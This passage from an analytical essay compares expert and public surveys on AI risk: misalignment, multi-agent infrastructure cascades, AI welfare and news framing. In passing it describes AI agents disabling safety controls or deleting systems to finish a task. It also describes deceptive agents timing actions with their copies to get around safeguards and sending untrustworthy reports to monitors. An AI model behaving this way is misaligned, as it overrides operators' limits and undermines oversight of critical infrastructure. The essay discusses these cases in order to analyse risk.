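However, a risk with a lower average severity can be more likely to cause a catastrophe. The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards, compared with 12.8% for false information, which had a higher average severity. In a hypothetical example, a risk with a 17% chance of catastrophic harm (level 5) and an 83% chance of substantial harm (level 3) has an average severity of 3.34. Another risk, with a 13% chance of level 5, a 20% chance of level 4 and a 67% chance of level 3, has a higher average of 3.46.

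### What counts as a catastrophe

The experts' scale covered ten kinds of harm. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths for physical harm, at least $100 billion for financial loss, and continental or global collapse for infrastructure, with "multiple countries without power" as the example.

The Iberian blackout fits that example because it left two countries without power, though it was far smaller than a continental collapse. An expert who took the example literally would expect such an event fairly often, with or without AI, while one who thought mainly of deaths would put the chance far lower. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same level may not mean equal harm in different columns. This matters more for infrastructure than for most of the other risks, because large blackouts are much more common than events that kill a million people.

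The percentages are probably too high. Domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though an event had to cause about 800 million deaths to count. The comparison between risks is more useful than the percentages, but experts rated only the risks they knew about, so partly different groups judged misalignment and multi-agent risks.

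### Where the infrastructure concern fits

Multi-agent risks are the category that most closely matches emergent behaviour in infrastructure. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, attributes these risks to the incentives of AI systems or to the structure of the system they form, and lists cascading failures among the results. But the category also includes conflicts between AI agents unconnected to infrastructure. It excludes some of the best-documented infrastructure cases, such as the Virginia data centres that disconnected from the grid at the same time, because no AI agents were involved.

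Lack of robustness is a poorer match because it describes AI that performs badly, whereas emergent behaviour can arise when every component performs well. The two can still overlap in practice. One expert thought that fragile AI could cause a catastrophe if it supported critical national infrastructure without a backup.

Some experts raised the infrastructure concern under misalignment instead. One expected many narrow AI systems, each pursuing a goal such as maximising profit or managing a power grid, to cause a lot of economic and social damage even without a superintelligent system. Another, asked about top concerns, feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents so completely that nobody could switch them off to find a fault. That expert worried mainly about the loss of human control and saw multi-agent risks as one way it could happen.

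The concern is therefore spread over at least three categories, so the score for any one of them probably understates how many experts share it. Another expert doubted that multi-agent risks belong in a separate category, since they mostly make other risks worse. This view is reasonable because a cascade among AI systems can begin with a cyberattack, an unreliable model or an ordinary power cut, and whoever classifies it has to choose between how it began and how it spread.

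The study's industry categories also make its results harder to interpret. They group electricity and water companies with shops, warehouses and transport, and telecommunications and data processing with publishing and film. The experts rated the second group, the information sector, among the most vulnerable to AI risks, but largely because of disinformation and loss of privacy. The high rating therefore can't be read as a warning about mobile networks or cloud services.

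The experts' division of responsibility also doesn't fully suit infrastructure. They assigned most of it to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave minimal to moderate responsibility to "affected stakeholders", meaning those indirectly affected by AI decisions. A grid operator would fall into this group if thousands of other companies' car chargers disturbed its network, yet it may be the only one that can see the total load and notice the chargers acting together. But regulators and standards bodies can set rules for every charger, as British regulators did with random delays, so the experts' emphasis on governance seems right for this case.

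### How the experts judged AI welfare

The low ratings for AI welfare are weak evidence of how important the experts thought it was. All ten kinds of harm on the scale concerned people, institutions, property or the environment. Experts were told to rate AI welfare using the column for human and civil rights, adjusted for AI systems, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn readers not to treat the low ratings as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

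An average would mislead anyway, because the views in the written comments differ so widely. One expert was almost certain that the risk was "nothing", but added that if AI systems could suffer, developers might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming has. Another listed the neglect of AI welfare among the three most serious AI risks, alongside cyberweapons and biological weapons. A third thought current AI systems very probably had no welfare to protect, and worried that people who mistakenly believed otherwise might make harmful decisions.

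These people disagree about whether AI systems can have experiences at all, and there is no accepted test for that. Disagreement about the odds of a blackout is different because engineers can reduce it by measuring the grid.

### What experts choose when they have to rank

Every expert in the Delphi study was also asked to name the three risks that worried them most. They could choose risks outside their own field, so their choices measure attention better than the severity ratings do. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Nearly three quarters of the lists did not include even the top risk, so the experts shared no single priority that far outranked infrastructure.

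Rankings for concern and severity sometimes differed widely. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may notice some risks outside their field more than others, or may care about harms that the scale did not capture.

Multi-agent risks get more attention in a survey about research priorities. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists in AI reliability and security to score research areas for importance and tractability, and multiplied the two scores to measure how promising each area was. The highest-ranked approach was forecasting what AI will be able to do, and six of the top ten involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Research on interactions between AI agents also ranked consistently high.

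*Expert Survey* interprets this as a sign of growing concern, which overstates the result a little. A subject that scores 4 out of 5 for both importance and tractability gets 16 points, while one that scores 5 for importance and 3 for tractability gets 15. Multi-agent research could therefore rank above work on a danger that the same specialists consider worse. The result does show that they think research can help solve the problem.

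Surveys of AI researchers have long asked about the most extreme outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. More than half also thought that six less extreme scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality.

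### What the public believes about AI minds

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public when AI systems might have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them.

| Median estimate | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems exist by 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
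| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| They will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The typical researcher and the typical member of the public gave similar answers about whether AI systems would have feelings within the next decade, and neither dismissed the possibility. More respondents supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

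The Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey covers both AI feelings and rebellion. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, about one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Support was 63% for a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% for a ban on sentient AI.

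Those are large majorities, but respondents give up nothing by supporting a ban, and they can support several without caring much about any of them. Suppose 70% of people say they worry about rebellious AI, 65% about power cuts and 60% about AI suffering. If a pollster made the same people choose only one, the shares might be 50%, 48% and 2%, or almost any other combination. We cannot work out the split from their answers to separate questions.

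Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) at RWTH Aachen University used a design better suited to comparing worries. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, 1,110 members of the public and 119 AI experts rated 71 short scenarios about AI on the same scales. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. When judging a scenario's overall value, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much. If experts generally discount risk like this, a scenario that alarms the public may get less attention from the people who build the systems. But the experts may also have known which risks were exaggerated.

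In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed a representative sample of the British public about eight common stories about AI. In the four pessimistic stories, people lose their humanity, become obsolete, grow alienated from one another, or face an uprising of machines. Only two of the eight stories produced more excitement than concern, and both were optimistic: AI makes life easier, and AI extends life. None of the eight was about infrastructure failing because its parts interact badly. That omission was reasonable in a study of familiar stories, but the results don't show whether people would worry about such failures if someone described one to them.

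To compare the three concerns fairly, a pollster would have to give the same people equally concrete examples. These might be a regional blackout after thousands of automatic devices respond to the same signal, an AI agent that disables a safety control to finish its task, and an AI system that suffers while it works. People would rate how likely and how harmful each one is, and say which they would spend public money on first. The pollster would have to vary the order of the examples, because a vivid first one could affect answers about the others.

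### How news coverage can favour a story about intent

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 30 years of articles in *The New York Times*. Coverage of AI grew sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about ethics and jobs grew, and so did fear of losing control of AI, even though AI agents could not yet delete a company's database. The study covers one newspaper and ends before language models became popular, so it is weak evidence about coverage today.

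Reporters also have practical reasons to prefer a story about a machine's decision. The Kiro outage made headlines partly because an AI tool had "decided" to delete a system, which makes a more interesting headline than a missing approval rule. Accurate explanations of large failures also arrive late. Most readers had presumably lost interest in the Iberian blackout by the time the expert panel explained it, and in November 2026 people online blamed AI agents for the outages before anyone had established the causes.

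Announcements of even careful research can lead with the most alarming examples. When MIT Sloan announced the Delphi results, it illustrated the risks with people who use AI to hack computer systems, design biological weapons or deploy autonomous weapons. The examples reflect the study, in which experts rated weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks, but a reader who saw only these examples would think mainly of people using AI to cause harm deliberately.

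### Whether dramatic fears distract from ordinary failures

Some critics argue that talk of conscious or rebellious machines draws attention away from harm that AI already does. *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The argument is especially strong for infrastructure, because an investigator who expects a disobedient machine will examine the AI model, and in many of the cases described earlier, such as the Cloudflare outage, the model was working normally. Talk of rebellion could also let a company discuss the mysteries of AI instead of its own missing safeguards.

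This argument includes the testable claim that people who hear about extinction become less worried about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

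That is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But the experiments tested harms that already receive a lot of coverage, such as discrimination and misinformation. Failures caused by interacting systems are less familiar, and people may need to hear about them before they can worry about them. The experiments also measured the effect of reading a few headlines once, not of years of films and news stories, and they did not test whether talk about AI feelings has the same effect.

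More importantly, worrying about a danger is different from giving it attention. A person can worry about two dangers as easily as one, but a parliamentary committee with two hours for AI has to divide them between topics, and a research funder has a limited number of grants. Discussion of extinction could therefore displace discussion of infrastructure even if nobody became less worried about blackouts. Researchers would have to study hearings, budgets and newspaper coverage to find out whether this happens. Fear of extinction could also increase the total attention given to AI risks, for example by persuading a government to set up an AI safety institute that then studies ordinary failures too. The distraction argument seems plausible for institutions, but these experiments neither support nor refute it there.

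### Whether rebellion and infrastructure failure are the same problem

Others reply that the distinction is becoming artificial, because AI agents now have access to real systems. An agent that ignores a restriction in order to finish its task is misaligned, and if it runs part of a data centre, the result is also an infrastructure failure. The incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face that worried Hochstein fit this description. One Delphi expert considered the companies that supply computing power extremely vulnerable to misalignment, because an AI system that controlled their computers could pursue its own goals much more effectively. The panel as a whole, however, rated those companies among the least vulnerable to AI risks.

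This view is right about an important group of cases. It is also practical, because several safeguards work whatever the cause. Restricting an agent to changing one server at a time limits the damage from a misunderstanding, a bad interaction with another agent or a deliberate attempt to escape control. Separate identities for agents and complete logs help investigators in all three cases.

But accidental failures and deliberate ones often need different remedies. Germany's solar plants had no goals to align, so better training for AI models would not have fixed their shared switch-off point. Many methods for controlling simple devices work only if the device isn't trying to defeat them. A random delay keeps 10,000 chargers from starting together, but an agent that wanted to coordinate with its copies could wait until the delay had passed. Monitoring has the same weakness, since a grid operator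 can trust a charger's readings in a way that it could not trust a deceptive agent's reports. Operators therefore need to prepare for deceptive agents without wasting effort on guarding against rebellion by chargers.

### Whether AI welfare competes with safety

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility of conscious or robustly agentic AI systems in the near future. They do not claim that any present system is conscious. They say companies should start to assess their systems and prepare policies while the question is uncertain, because companies could otherwise mistreat a very large number of beings without knowing it. On this view, if an AI system can suffer, its suffering matters whether or not there are blackouts, so AI welfare is no more a distraction from blackouts than animal welfare is from road safety.

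It is a persuasive reply to anyone who dismisses AI welfare merely because other problems are more urgent, but it does not quite show that the two never compete. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that the tension is moderately strong, because safety measures such as confinement, surveillance and shutdown would raise serious moral questions if the system had interests of its own. This hardly matters for most infrastructure, since nobody seriously suggests that a solar inverter has interests. It could matter for operators who rely on advanced AI agents and need to be able to stop them immediately. If those agents might have interests, designers would do well to find ways to pause them without lasting harm, which would also let investigators examine the agents' state after an incident.

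Belief in AI feelings could affect infrastructure even if no AI system ever has any. One Delphi expert thought it far more likely that AI systems would imitate the signs people use to recognise consciousness, such as emotion and an aversion to pain, and that people would then trust their advice or treat them as able to take responsibility. This would be dangerous in a control room, because an engineer who thinks of an on-call agent as a conscientious colleague may check its work less often and assume that it would mention a problem outside its own task. In the sepsis experiment, teams of AI agents often failed to mention such problems.
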